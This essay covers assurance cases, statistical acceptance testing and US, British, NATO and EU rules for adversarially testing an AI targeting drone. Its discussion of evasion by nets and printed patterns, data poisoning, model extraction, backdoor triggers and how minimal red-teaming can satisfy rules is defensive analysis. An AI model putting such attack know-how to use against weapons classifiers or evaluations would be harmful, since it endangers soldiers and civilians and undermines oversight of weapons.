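An assurance case starts from a main claim, for example that the drone is good enough to use against armoured vehicles in a certain region. Nobody can test "good enough", so the writer replaces it with something measurable, such as "the drone misses at most 10% of military vehicles". The writer then argues that this claim follows from several narrower ones, and keeps dividing claims until a test result or other evidence can support each one directly. Assumptions also become claims that need support. If the argument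 assumes that test images resemble those in use, the case must include evidence that they do.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, used this structure to connect a classifier to the rest of the machine. Two of them work at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which supported the research. Their example is an underwater robot that inspects pipelines and cables. They start with a hazard, such as the robot coming too close to a pipeline, and use a fault tree, a diagram of how failures combine, to trace it back to possible causes, one of which is a misclassified object. Engineers can then work out how often the classifier may be wrong from the acceptable risk for the whole robot.

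In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) recommend looking for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, and writing a counter-case that argues the opposite. One defeater is that a net hid a tank from the drone in a red-team trial. The supplier can answer it by repairing the model or narrowing the claim, for example to moving vehicles, which cannot drive far under a net.

Writing all this in one document can expose risks that separate reviews miss. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Pentagon's AI office, describes how separate teams can each approve an unsafe robot. The security testers look for familiar software flaws, the safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable, and nobody checks whether a patch in front of the camera can cause a dangerous movement.

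The structure does not settle how to combine a random-sample estimate with evidence from an attack. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this.

### Averaging over small cells

Dong and colleagues combine evidence about expected use with evidence about robustness to produce a single failure rate. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide all possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. The closest pair of differently labelled examples in the data shows how small the cells must be.
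2. Estimate for each cell i the probability Opᵢ that a random input in use falls into it, by smoothing over the inputs collected so far.
3. Estimate the share λᵢ of inputs in the cell that the model gets wrong, by trying random ones. A cell that contains a labelled example takes its label. An empty cell takes the label that the model itself gives most often. A cell with conflicting labels counts as a complete failure.
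4. Weight each cell by its expected use and add up:

λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ

Dong and colleagues first tried this on points in a square, with two classes and 62,500 cells. The estimated failure rate was 0.49%, but the model got 1.8% of the test points wrong. If the data represent actual use, as the method assumes, both figures estimate the same quantity and should roughly agree, yet Dong and colleagues take the low estimate as a sign of robustness. Part of the gap may come from the empty cells, where the method treats the model's own vote as the correct label. If the model is wrong throughout such a cell, the method records no failure.

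The published upper bound of 0.4899% follows from the formula only if the figure labeled as the variance in the results table is really the standard deviation. If the figure is a variance, the bound is about 0.88%.

Photographs have too many cells to examine them all, so the method compresses each picture into a few numbers, uses those to estimate how often different kinds of picture will come up in use, and tests the cells around a random sample of the collected pictures. On CIFAR-10, the set of tiny pictures described earlier, training on attacked images raised the ordinary test error from 8.5% to 16.3% but lowered the estimated failure rate, which accounts for random changes to the pixels, from 31.5% to 9.7%. A buyer who compared only the test errors would have chosen the model with the higher estimated failure rate.

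Dong and colleagues also applied the method to the underwater robot in simulation and to a real ground robot that recognises road signs. The table gives the detectors' average precision on test pictures, out of 100.

| Robot | Objects | Ordinary training | Training on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater, simulated | 6 | 91.7 | 85.4 |
| Ground, real | 5 | 98.8 | 80.1 |

For the underwater robot, training on attacked images lowered the estimated failure rate. For the ground robot, the same training reduced ordinary performance so much that Dong and colleagues warn of an overall loss of reliability. Precision on one-way signs, for example, dropped from 99 to 52. The assessment method is useful here because it can show when a gain in robustness comes with too large a loss of accuracy.

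#### Why the result is still an average

The weights Opᵢ describe expected use, so an enemy can change them. Take three groups of pictures with invented failure rates:

| Vehicles | Share in expected use | Failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | 90% | 0.5% | 0.45% |
| Partly hidden by trees | 9.9% | 5% | 0.50% |
| Under nets | 0.1% | 60% | 0.06% |

The total is about 1%. If the enemy puts nets over half of its vehicles, the total rises to about 30%, although no failure rate in the table has changed. A buyer who has the separate rates can at least recalculate the total with new weights, which is impossible with the total alone.

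For images, the method also tests only small neighbourhoods around images that have already been collected, and a tank under an unfamiliar camouflage net lies outside all of them. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, object more generally that robustness around single inputs is not evidence that a whole system is robust. Dong and colleagues do not claim to have covered deliberate attacks, and they leave the security part of their template empty.

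### Two lines of evidence for one claim

Another approach uses the two kinds of evidence in separate arguments for the same claim, so that one argument can still hold if the other proves faulty. Engineers call this a two-legged argument. A British defence standard from 1997 suggested basing one leg on mathematical proof and the other on statistical testing.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, calculated how much confidence a second leg adds to an argument. In their example, the claim is that a safety system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The testing leg is a run of 4,602 tests without a failure, and it depends on an oracle, which decides whether each test answer was right. The other leg is a proof that the software meets its specification, and it depends on the specification being right. They assume that a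 system always passes a leg if the oracle or specification behind it is wrong.

In their most favourable example, each leg alone leaves 12% doubt, and the two together leave 4.5%. They describe the errors in the specification and the oracle as positively associated, but the probabilities they list give a negative association, because the oracle is less likely to be wrong when the specification is wrong (29%) than when it is right (62%). The table repeats their calculation with the same overall error rates but different associations.

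| Errors in specification and oracle | Doubt, proof only | Doubt, testing only | Doubt, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One makes the other less likely (published example) | 12% | 12% | 4.5% |
| Unrelated | 12% | 13% | 6.9% |
| Tend to occur together | 12% | 13% | 9.1% |

The last row is the most realistic, because people who misunderstand what a system should do will probably also misjudge its answers. In that row, the second leg removes only about a quarter of the doubt. Multiplying the two doubts, as if the legs were independent, would leave less than 2% doubt in every row. Most of the remaining doubt comes from the possibility that both the specification and the oracle are wrong, in which case passing both tests provides no evidence.

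#### How good news can lower confidence

Adding a second leg to an argument can lower confidence in its claim. In another of Littlewood and Wright's examples, confidence starts at 80.0%. The proof alone raises it to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without a failure would instead raise it to 99.96%, but the two together raise it to only 96.7%.

This happens because, in this example, under 1% of systems pass the proof if the specification is right, but all of them pass if it is wrong. A pass is therefore a reason to suspect the specification. If the specification is wrong, the same people probably got the oracle wrong too, so the clean test record also becomes weaker evidence. Adding the proof raises the probability that both are wrong from 0.04% after the tests alone to 3.7%.

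Littlewood and Wright chose these numbers to show what can happen, and they do not claim that real experts hold such beliefs. But their reasoning also applies to the drone. If the random-sample test and the red-team trials use the same simulator, and it models netting badly, the drone can do well in both because of that flaw. Similarly, a sensible buyer may doubt a red team that finds nothing at all.

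A more basic problem with using these two results as legs of one argument is that they support different claims. The drone's test on natural images limits only p, the failure rate without countermeasures, and the red-team trials limit only q, the failure rate with them. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, a 2026 paper on confidence in assurance cases, separates evidence about the same claim from evidence about different claims. For the same claim, it averages sources that depend on each other, so a second source that agrees with the first adds nothing. Results about different claims, like the drone's, need a logical argument that connects the claims.

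### A worked acceptance decision

The buyer can therefore make a separate claim for each condition and combine the failure rates only at the end. Suppose an army will accept the drone if it misses at most 10% of military vehicles. The drone classified 299 of 299 natural images correctly. A red team with 30 working days and a captured copy of the model developed a way of arranging nets. The nets hid the vehicle in six of 40 new encounters drawn at random from those the army expects.

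Pooling these results into six failures in 339 trials, or 1.8%, would be wrong. That rate would apply only if countermeasures were present in 40 of every 339 encounters, a proportion that comes from the testers having the budget for 40 red-team trials.

At 95% confidence each, the bounds are 1.0% for p and 27.5% for q. To make both hold together with 95% confidence, the buyer allows each a risk of 2.5%:

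(1 − p)²⁹⁹ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 1.2%

For q, the bound is the failure rate at which six or fewer failures in 40 trials would have a probability of 2.5%:

Σ C(40, k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)⁴⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.025, summed from k = 0 to 6, which gives q ≈ 29.8%

C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 40 trials fail. A second countermeasure, such as a paint scheme, would need its own trials and bound.

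#### The countermeasures nobody listed

No test covers tricks that the red team did not think of. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) addresses a similar problem with a car that has to recognise stop signs in Germany but may cross into France. The researchers assume that the classifier always fails outside the conditions it was tested for. If the target is to miss at most 0.2% of signs, and 0.05% of uses fall outside those conditions, the tests have to show a miss rate of at most about 0.15%. If 0.2% of uses fall outside, even a perfect test result only just meets the target.

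The same assumption gives the drone's case an explicit remainder. Let u be the share of encounters with unlisted countermeasures, all of which count as failures. The mixture formula from earlier then becomes

fielded failure rate ≤ (1 − a − u)p + aq + u

where a is the share of encounters in which the enemy uses the nets.

| Share with nets (a) | Observed rates, u = 0 | Upper bound, u = 0 | Upper bound, u = 5% |
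|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.2% | 6.2% |
| 5% | 0.8% | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 4.1% | 9.0% |
| 30% | 4.5% | 9.8% | 14.7% |
| 60% | 9.0% | 18.4% | 23.3% |
| 90% | 13.5% | 27.0% | 31.9% |

The drone meets the 10% limit as long as the enemy uses nets in no more than about 31% of encounters. If another 5% of encounters involve something unlisted, the maximum share for nets falls to 13%. These break-even points are more useful to a buyer than a single estimate of a, since intelligence officers may be able to say whether the share for nets is above or below 31% without knowing it exactly.

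The calculation also shows which further tests are worth running. At a = 30% and u = 0, testing ten times as many natural images, all classified correctly, would lower the upper bound only from 9.8% to 9.0%, while running ten times as many red-team trials, with the same share of failures, would lower it to about 6.5%.

### When the enemy chooses how often

The main objection to this table is that *a* is not fixed. According to the bounds, a net raises a tank's chance of escaping detection by nearly 29 percentage points. If a tank is worth $3 million and every detected tank is lost, a net that may cost $5,000 saves about $860,000 per encounter. An enemy that knows this will use nets wherever it can, and *a* will rise until something other than price limits it, such as the need to move and shoot. *Adversarial classification* (2018) models attackers this way, as weighing the expected gain from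 an attack against its cost.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) proves that an adversary can stay inactive until a system is certified and then attack, and that no method of assessment prevents this. Watching the adversary before certification is therefore not enough. The proof assumes that the adversary can see when certification happens, that nobody can revoke it, and that nobody inspects the system's later results. A buyer can change the last two conditions, which is another reason to let evidence expire.

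#### Planning for the best response

Game theory offers a stricter rule. The buyer assumes that the enemy will respond to each weapon in the most damaging way available, and chooses the weapon with the lowest failure rate under that response:

choose d to minimise [max over e in E of failure rate(d, e)]

Here d is a weapon and E is the set of things the enemy can do. If the enemy can put nets on every vehicle, a is 1 and the buyer no longer needs to estimate it. The drone's upper bound is then 29.8%, so the drone fails the 10% standard.

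*Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (2022) proposes a comparable rule for software used as evidence in criminal trials, such as programs that interpret mixed DNA samples. A program passes only if it performs acceptably on every distribution of inputs in a chosen family, so a very good result on simple samples cannot make up for a bad one on difficult samples.

The rule depends heavily on what E includes. If E includes unlisted countermeasures that always work, every weapon has a worst-case failure rate of 100% and the rule cannot choose between them. The buyer has to restrict E to what an enemy could achieve with a stated amount of effort, which still requires a judgement about the enemy.

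Even with a sensible E, the rule can be too pessimistic. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, list the main complaints about game theory. It assumes the most damaging attack, which leads to expensive protection, although real opponents are often less ruthless or less calculating. It also usually assumes that each side knows what the other believes, which is unlikely in a war. For example, an enemy may not know that its nets work, because a drone that misses a tank flies on.

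#### A middle way

Banks and colleagues prefer adversarial risk analysis, in which the buyer works through the enemy's decision while unsure of the enemy's aims, costs and beliefs. The buyer expresses this uncertainty as probabilities, draws many possible enemies at random, and calculates what each would do. The results give a probability for each enemy action, and the buyer chooses the weapon that does best on average. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) presents the method as a remedy for both game theory, which tends to be too conservative, and conventional risk analysis, which leaves out the enemy's strategic thinking.

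For the drone, suppose that 45% of the simulated enemies notice that nets work and use them on 60% of their vehicles, while the rest use them on 10%. The average a is then

0.45 × 60% + 0.55 × 10% = 32.5%

With u = 0, the upper bound on the drone's failure rate is 10.5%, so the buyer rejects the drone. If only 35% of the simulated enemies notice, the bound is 9.1% and the buyer accepts the drone. The decision therefore depends on a guess about how observant the enemy is. Banks and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities of the opponent's actions are the hardest part to obtain. The method puts the guess about the enemy in writing, where other experts can challenge it.

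### Comparing the drone with what it would replace

A fixed standard such as 10% can do harm if the army has nothing better than the drone being tested. If the army rejects the drone, it will go on using its existing weapons, and the enemy has countermeasures against those too. French railway law instead requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, a principle that Dong and colleagues mention as a possible model for autonomous systems.

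The comparison is only fair if both weapons face an enemy. Here are invented failure rates for the new drone and for an older one that a human operator flies over a video link:

| | No countermeasure | Nets | Printed pattern | Jamming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drone | 1% | 15% | 45% | 5% |
| Human-flown drone | 8% | 35% | 8% | 70% |

The new drone does better than the old one in a trial with nets but worse in a trial with a pattern designed to fool its model. Neither trial is enough to choose between them, because the enemy will print patterns against the new drone and jam the old one. The buyer should therefore compare the new drone's 45% failure rate against patterns with the old drone's 70% under jamming. The new drone is better by this measure, although a 10% limit on failures under the enemy's best response would exclude it.

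The frequency of attacks still matters. If the enemy can jam only half of the encounters, the human-flown drone fails in

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 8% = 39%

of them. It is then the better choice, provided the enemy can put the pattern on every vehicle.

Comparing two weapons can also take fewer trials than bounding one weapon's failure rate, especially if both face the same encounters. Suppose that in 40 encounters with nets, the new drone misses six vehicles and the old one misses 14, including three that both miss. The new drone alone then missed three vehicles, and the old one alone missed 11. If the two were equally good, the new drone would account for three or fewer of those 14 misses only about 2.9% of the time. The 40 trials are therefore fairly strong evidence that the new drone beats the old one against nets, even though they could only limit its failure rate to about 30%.

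The data on human operators needed for such a comparison often do not exist. Dong and colleagues found no good statistics on how well human divers and remote operators inspect underwater equipment, and they urge the industry to collect them. An army would have to run its operators through the red team's trials as well, with the same jamming and time pressure.

The comparison has to include false alarms as well as misses, and account for how often the army will use each weapon. A drone that needs no trained pilot may fly ten times as many missions as the old one. If it attacks civilian vehicles at the same rate per mission, it will then attack ten times as many of them.

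## What defence rules require of adversarial testing

Laws and defence ministry rules require an army to run some tests on a weapon and leave others to its judgement. The most detailed public rules are American. In these documents, "must" and "will" mean that something is required, and "may" means that it is optional. Testers who are required to "consider" an attack have to think about it but don't have to carry it out.

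Four documents bear on a weapon like the drone with an image classifier:

- Manual 5000.101 is the DoD manual on AI-enabled systems. It covers operational tests, in which trained troops use the weapon under realistic conditions. It also covers live-fire tests, which measure how well the weapon survives an enemy's attacks and how well it destroys its targets.
- Manual 5000.99, the Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), covers enemy action against any system, from missiles to jamming and hacking.
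- Manual 5000.103, the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), covers cyber tests during development. It took effect in February 2026, after the department had changed its name.
- Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets policy for weapons with autonomous functions.

| Document | Subject of the passage | Force |
|---|---|---|
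| 5000.101, live-fire tests | Poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction | Must include |
| 5000.101, test plans | Conditions outside expected limits, with malicious poisoning as an example | Must account for |
| 5000.101, tests of the model itself | Performance under adversarial attack | May include |
| 5000.99, operational tests | Adversarial tests by people who act as the enemy | Must include |
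| 5000.99, AI components | Attacks on AI and data | Consider |
| 5000.103, AI components | Poisoning, altered analytics and model extraction | Consider |
| 3000.09, all covered weapons | Working as expected against an enemy who adapts | Must ensure |

### How little can satisfy the strongest rule

Live-fire tests under Manual 5000.101 must include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". In security research, interrogation usually means querying a model to learn how it behaves, and extraction means stealing a copy of it or of its training data. The manual's glossary instead defines extraction as retrieving information from data with AI techniques. That is an ordinary use of AI, not an attack on it, so a tester who followed the glossary literally would not try to steal the model.

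The glossary is more helpful on evasion. Its definition covers any deliberate attempt to deceive an AI system, so nets, printed patterns and decoys all count. Its definition of poisoning includes tampering with test data as well as training data. A dishonest supplier could make a bad model pass by altering the test images.

The rule does not specify how much of each attack a test must include. A team that flew the drone once against one tank under one net would have included evasion. If the drone found the tank, the failure rate against that net could still be as high as 95% under the zero-failure formula.

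The rules require planners to identify and prioritise test cases for conditions that could push the system outside its expected limits, but they mention malicious poisoning only as an example of such a condition. Test cases also cannot reveal a backdoor whose trigger the testers don't know. The rules on access are more useful, because the programme manager must make sure that testers get the training data, the trained models and the technical specifications. With these, a buyer can retrain the model from scratch, and a red team can attack it as an enemy with a captured copy would.

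The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, or to generative AI. The Pentagon plans to extend it to both once test methods for them have matured. The manual covers the drone's classifier because it learned from labelled pictures, but it would not cover a controller that had learned to fly by trial and error. This gap matters because the excluded systems are not known to be safer. KataGo, for example, learned largely by reinforcement, and attackers beat it repeatedly.

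#### No pass mark and no attacker budget

Manual 5000.101 sets no pass mark for any attack and no minimum budget for the attackers, and it gives no method for combining their results with a random-sample estimate. Testers must define for themselves what makes a test adequate, while each programme's own requirements set the performance the system must reach. Testers must also develop a rationale for the system's performance across all the conditions in which it will operate. This amounts to much of an assurance case, though the manual does not call it one.

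The consequences of a false alarm vary so much between weapons that a single pass mark would be too strict for some and too lax for others. This is a good reason not to prescribe one, but it does not explain why the rules don't require testers to report the attackers' time, money and access, which testers could do for any weapon. DARPA's SABER programme is an attempt to supply the missing method for adversarial testing.

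### More exact rules for jamming and hacking

The Pentagon has tested weapons against jamming for decades, and its rules on jamming are far more precise. Under Manual 5000.99, test reports must give the ratio of jamming power to signal power and how long a jamming technique takes to do harm. Testers must also find the thresholds up to which a system can operate "at a stated likelihood of success". These rules come close to requiring what a buyer needs, which is a curve showing how reliability changes with jamming power.

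Cyber testers must record the tool and the "time on keyboard" for every activity, whether or not it succeeded. Their plans must describe what access the attacker starts with, and the testers must normally test attackers with and without physical access. A buyer therefore gets a record of the failed attempts but only part of the attackers' effort, because time on keyboard leaves out planning, as some of the Swedish students' records did.

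For attacks on AI, the same manual merely directs testers to consider them.

The rules on lethality cover camouflage, whether or not the weapon uses AI. Planners must evaluate how enemy countermeasures reduce an offensive weapon's effect. The final report must cover the enemy's "signature management", which means controlling how a target appears to sensors, for example by putting a net over a tank. Planners also have to assess coordinated attacks, such as shelling and jamming at the same time.

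Operational testers have to represent the enemy's most likely and most dangerous "validated" courses of action. Validation keeps fanciful threats from using up the test budget, but it may also exclude tricks that intelligence analysts have not yet seen. It would probably have excluded a Marine dressed as a fir tree, for example. By contrast, the Department of Defense normally requires cyber test plans to let testers explore the system freely.

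The rules are also weak on updates. Testers must repeat regression tests for each acquisition decision, but whether they must repeat adversarial tests depends on the procurement route. A retrained model could therefore go through all the regression tests again without any new adversarial testing.

#### An attack as part of the acceptance decision

The 2026 cyber manual gives adversarial testing the most weight in acceptance. Before the government accepts a product, a test team independent of its developers looks for weaknesses and recommends accepting the product or returning it for repair. The programme manager makes the decision. Test plans may not leave out a component on the grounds that it is already known to fail.

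The Department of War manual's list of AI attacks omits evasion, such as hiding under a camouflage net. This is understandable in a document on hacking, since using a net does not involve hacking. But passing the cyber tests would not show whether a net can defeat the system.

Its methods for finding hidden behaviour also suit ordinary software better than image classifiers. One of them, automated fuzzing, feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs to try to set off a hidden trigger. For the 30-square painted trigger described earlier, a tester would need about a billion random patterns on average, even knowing where on the tank to put them.

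The manual also lists bug bounties, in which outsiders compete to find weaknesses. These outsiders have many different ideas, so they can find flaws that a single team would probably overlook.

### Autonomous weapons and an enemy who adapts

The first version of Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, named jamming, spoofing, decoys and other enemy countermeasures as possible causes of failure, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The 2023 version requires tests to ensure that a weapon works as expected against adaptive adversaries who take realistic and practicable countermeasures. Later changes to the weapon need further tests, including regression tests of the software.

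Taken seriously, the word "adaptive" in the directive calls for a red team that sees how the drone responds and tries again. A fixed list of tricks is not enough, because the enemy will not stick to it. But the directive does not specify how many times the team should try, so two programmes could apply the same sentence with very different rigour.

The directive requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary can waive this review when the military need is urgent.

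In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed January 2023 as the latest update. On 5 June, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered a new version within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but no replacement seems to have become public by early December.

The memorandum orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and reverses several of the previous administration's oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). But it also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), and to be tested for security and reliability, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. A programme could meet the reliability requirement with a random-sample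 test alone. How much adversarial testing is still required will therefore depend on the new directive's wording.

#### Congress

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires a department-wide policy on protecting AI from threats such as model tampering and extraction. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a draft act for fiscal year 2027 that would go further by writing the standard of "adaptive adversaries" into law and making the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

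The draft does not oppose autonomous weapons. It largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026), a bill whose stated purpose includes maximising the military's use of autonomy and AI. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would help an army learn from weapons already in use.

The House version, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (Rogers, 2026), includes a section on standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones. It was still a bill on 8 December 2026, so the section was not yet binding.

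### A smaller office to enforce the rules

The test office, DOT&E, wrote Manuals 5000.101 and 5000.99. It approves test plans and decides on exceptions for the programmes on its oversight list. The armed services run most of the tests, so the office mainly provides an independent check on people who may want their weapon to pass.

In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test office's staff cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half the previous number. He said an internal review had found redundant work, and he expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year. The Arms Control Association reports that the next budget request would reduce the office's funding by two-thirds. The Senate committee wants to give the office more work that same year.

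The cuts left the manuals unchanged, and they do not prove that tests have become worse. The office still published its report for the 2025 fiscal year, which criticised missile-defence tests for covering too few realistic countermeasures. However, Manual 5000.101 leaves so much to judgement that its effect depends on who reviews the plans. A reviewer with time and expertise can reject a plan that tests evasion with a single net, but the plan passes as compliant if nobody has time to examine it.

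### Britain, NATO and the European Union

Britain's main document is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. Its first part, a directive that the ministry's staff must follow, puts into practice five ethical principles from 2022. One of these is that AI-enabled systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. The word "demonstrably" means that whoever wants to use a system must prove it has these qualities. The principle is less specific than the American rule for live-fire tests because it doesn't name any attacks. British defence safety rules also rely on a safety case, a form of assurance case, which is an obvious place for a team to record evidence from attacks.

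NATO's members agreed in 2021 that AI applications would have well-defined uses and that testing would cover their safety, security and robustness within those uses. The American manual defines "reliable" in nearly the same words. Limiting testing to defined uses is sensible for a civilian product, since a maker cannot be responsible for every misuse, but in war the enemy has every reason to push a weapon outside its defined use. A drone approved for use against tanks in open country will face tanks hidden under nets as soon as the enemy learns that nets work.

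The European Defence Agency's 2025 white paper on trustworthy AI in defence makes recommendations but sets no rules. The most specific European list of attacks is in a civilian law, the EU's AI Act, which requires protection, where appropriate, against poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to make a model err. The act applies these duties to high-risk systems such as those used in hiring and border control, but exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

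The Pentagon's 2025 guidebooks on developmental testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems are also only advice. Programme managers need not follow them, so they are most useful to testers who already want to do more than the manuals require.

### More testing or faster fielding?

The dispute is over how long troops should wait for a weapon while a red team looks for weaknesses in it. Nobody involved argues for fielding weapons without any tests.

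The Pentagon's leadership has mostly pressed for speed. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November 2026 it issued a memo to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. The best evidence for moving faster comes from Ukraine. Daniel Patt estimated that a new weapon there stays at its peak for about two weeks. Manual 5000.99 requires testers to submit the final test plan for a weapon on the oversight list at least 30 days before the test starts. If Patt is right, the weapon could pass its peak while the plan was still awaiting approval.

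Manual 5000.101 takes some account of this. Testers must keep pace with the model's development and automate their tests as far as they can. They must also support monitoring in the field and a way to return to an earlier version. These rules help with regression tests, but a red team cannot automate physical work such as driving a tank into a wood and covering it with branches.

In June, US senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it balances rapid adoption against foreign manipulation designed to cause friendly fire or civilian harm. He also asked whether adversaries might use such incidents to undermine American access to bases in allied countries. If so, an enemy could benefit from a false alarm even if it had no effect on the enemy's own tank losses. The failure of published defences for Go programs and language models also supports the demand for thorough tests, because most of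 those defences would have passed a short test that used old attacks.

#### When a delay pays for itself

A simple calculation shows what the two sides would have to agree on. Suppose a new drone finds 80% of tanks, but with probability w it has a weakness that lets the enemy reduce this to 20%. The army's present weapon finds 50%. If the army fields the drone at once and the weakness exists, the enemy exploits it immediately, and the army needs three months to notice and repair it. The average detection rate over the first year is then

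(1 − w) × 80% + w × (3 × 20% + 9 × 80%) / 12 = 80% − 15% × w

Alternatively, the army keeps its present weapon for two months while a red team finds the weakness and the supplier repairs it. The average is then

(2 × 50% + 10 × 80%) / 12 = 75%

Testing first gives the better average if w is above one-third. The table varies one assumption at a time.

| Length of the test | Weaknesses the test finds | Time to notice and repair in use | Testing first is better if w is above |
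|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | all | 3 months | 33% |
| 1 month | all | 3 months | 17% |
| 2 months | all | 6 months | 17% |
| 2 months | half | 3 months | 67% |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. A long test by a mediocre red team is hard to justify, while a short test by a good one is worthwhile even if serious weaknesses are fairly rare. How long it takes to notice a weakness in use matters just as much. Advocates of learning in use assume that this time is short, which is plausible if an operator watches the video but much less plausible if jamming cuts the link.

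Detection rates also don't measure the harm Gallego's letter is about. An army can repair a model after three months of missed tanks, but it cannot undo an attack on a bus. A buyer could reasonably field a drone early for reconnaissance but require a test against decoys and false targets before the drone carries a warhead.

The argument for learning in use is also much weaker in peacetime. A country at war gets new evidence every day, but a missile in a depot is not being used against an enemy, and its first real trial may be an attack that the enemy has spent years preparing. Delaying such a weapon by two months does very little harm, and a red team is the only opponent it will face before the war.
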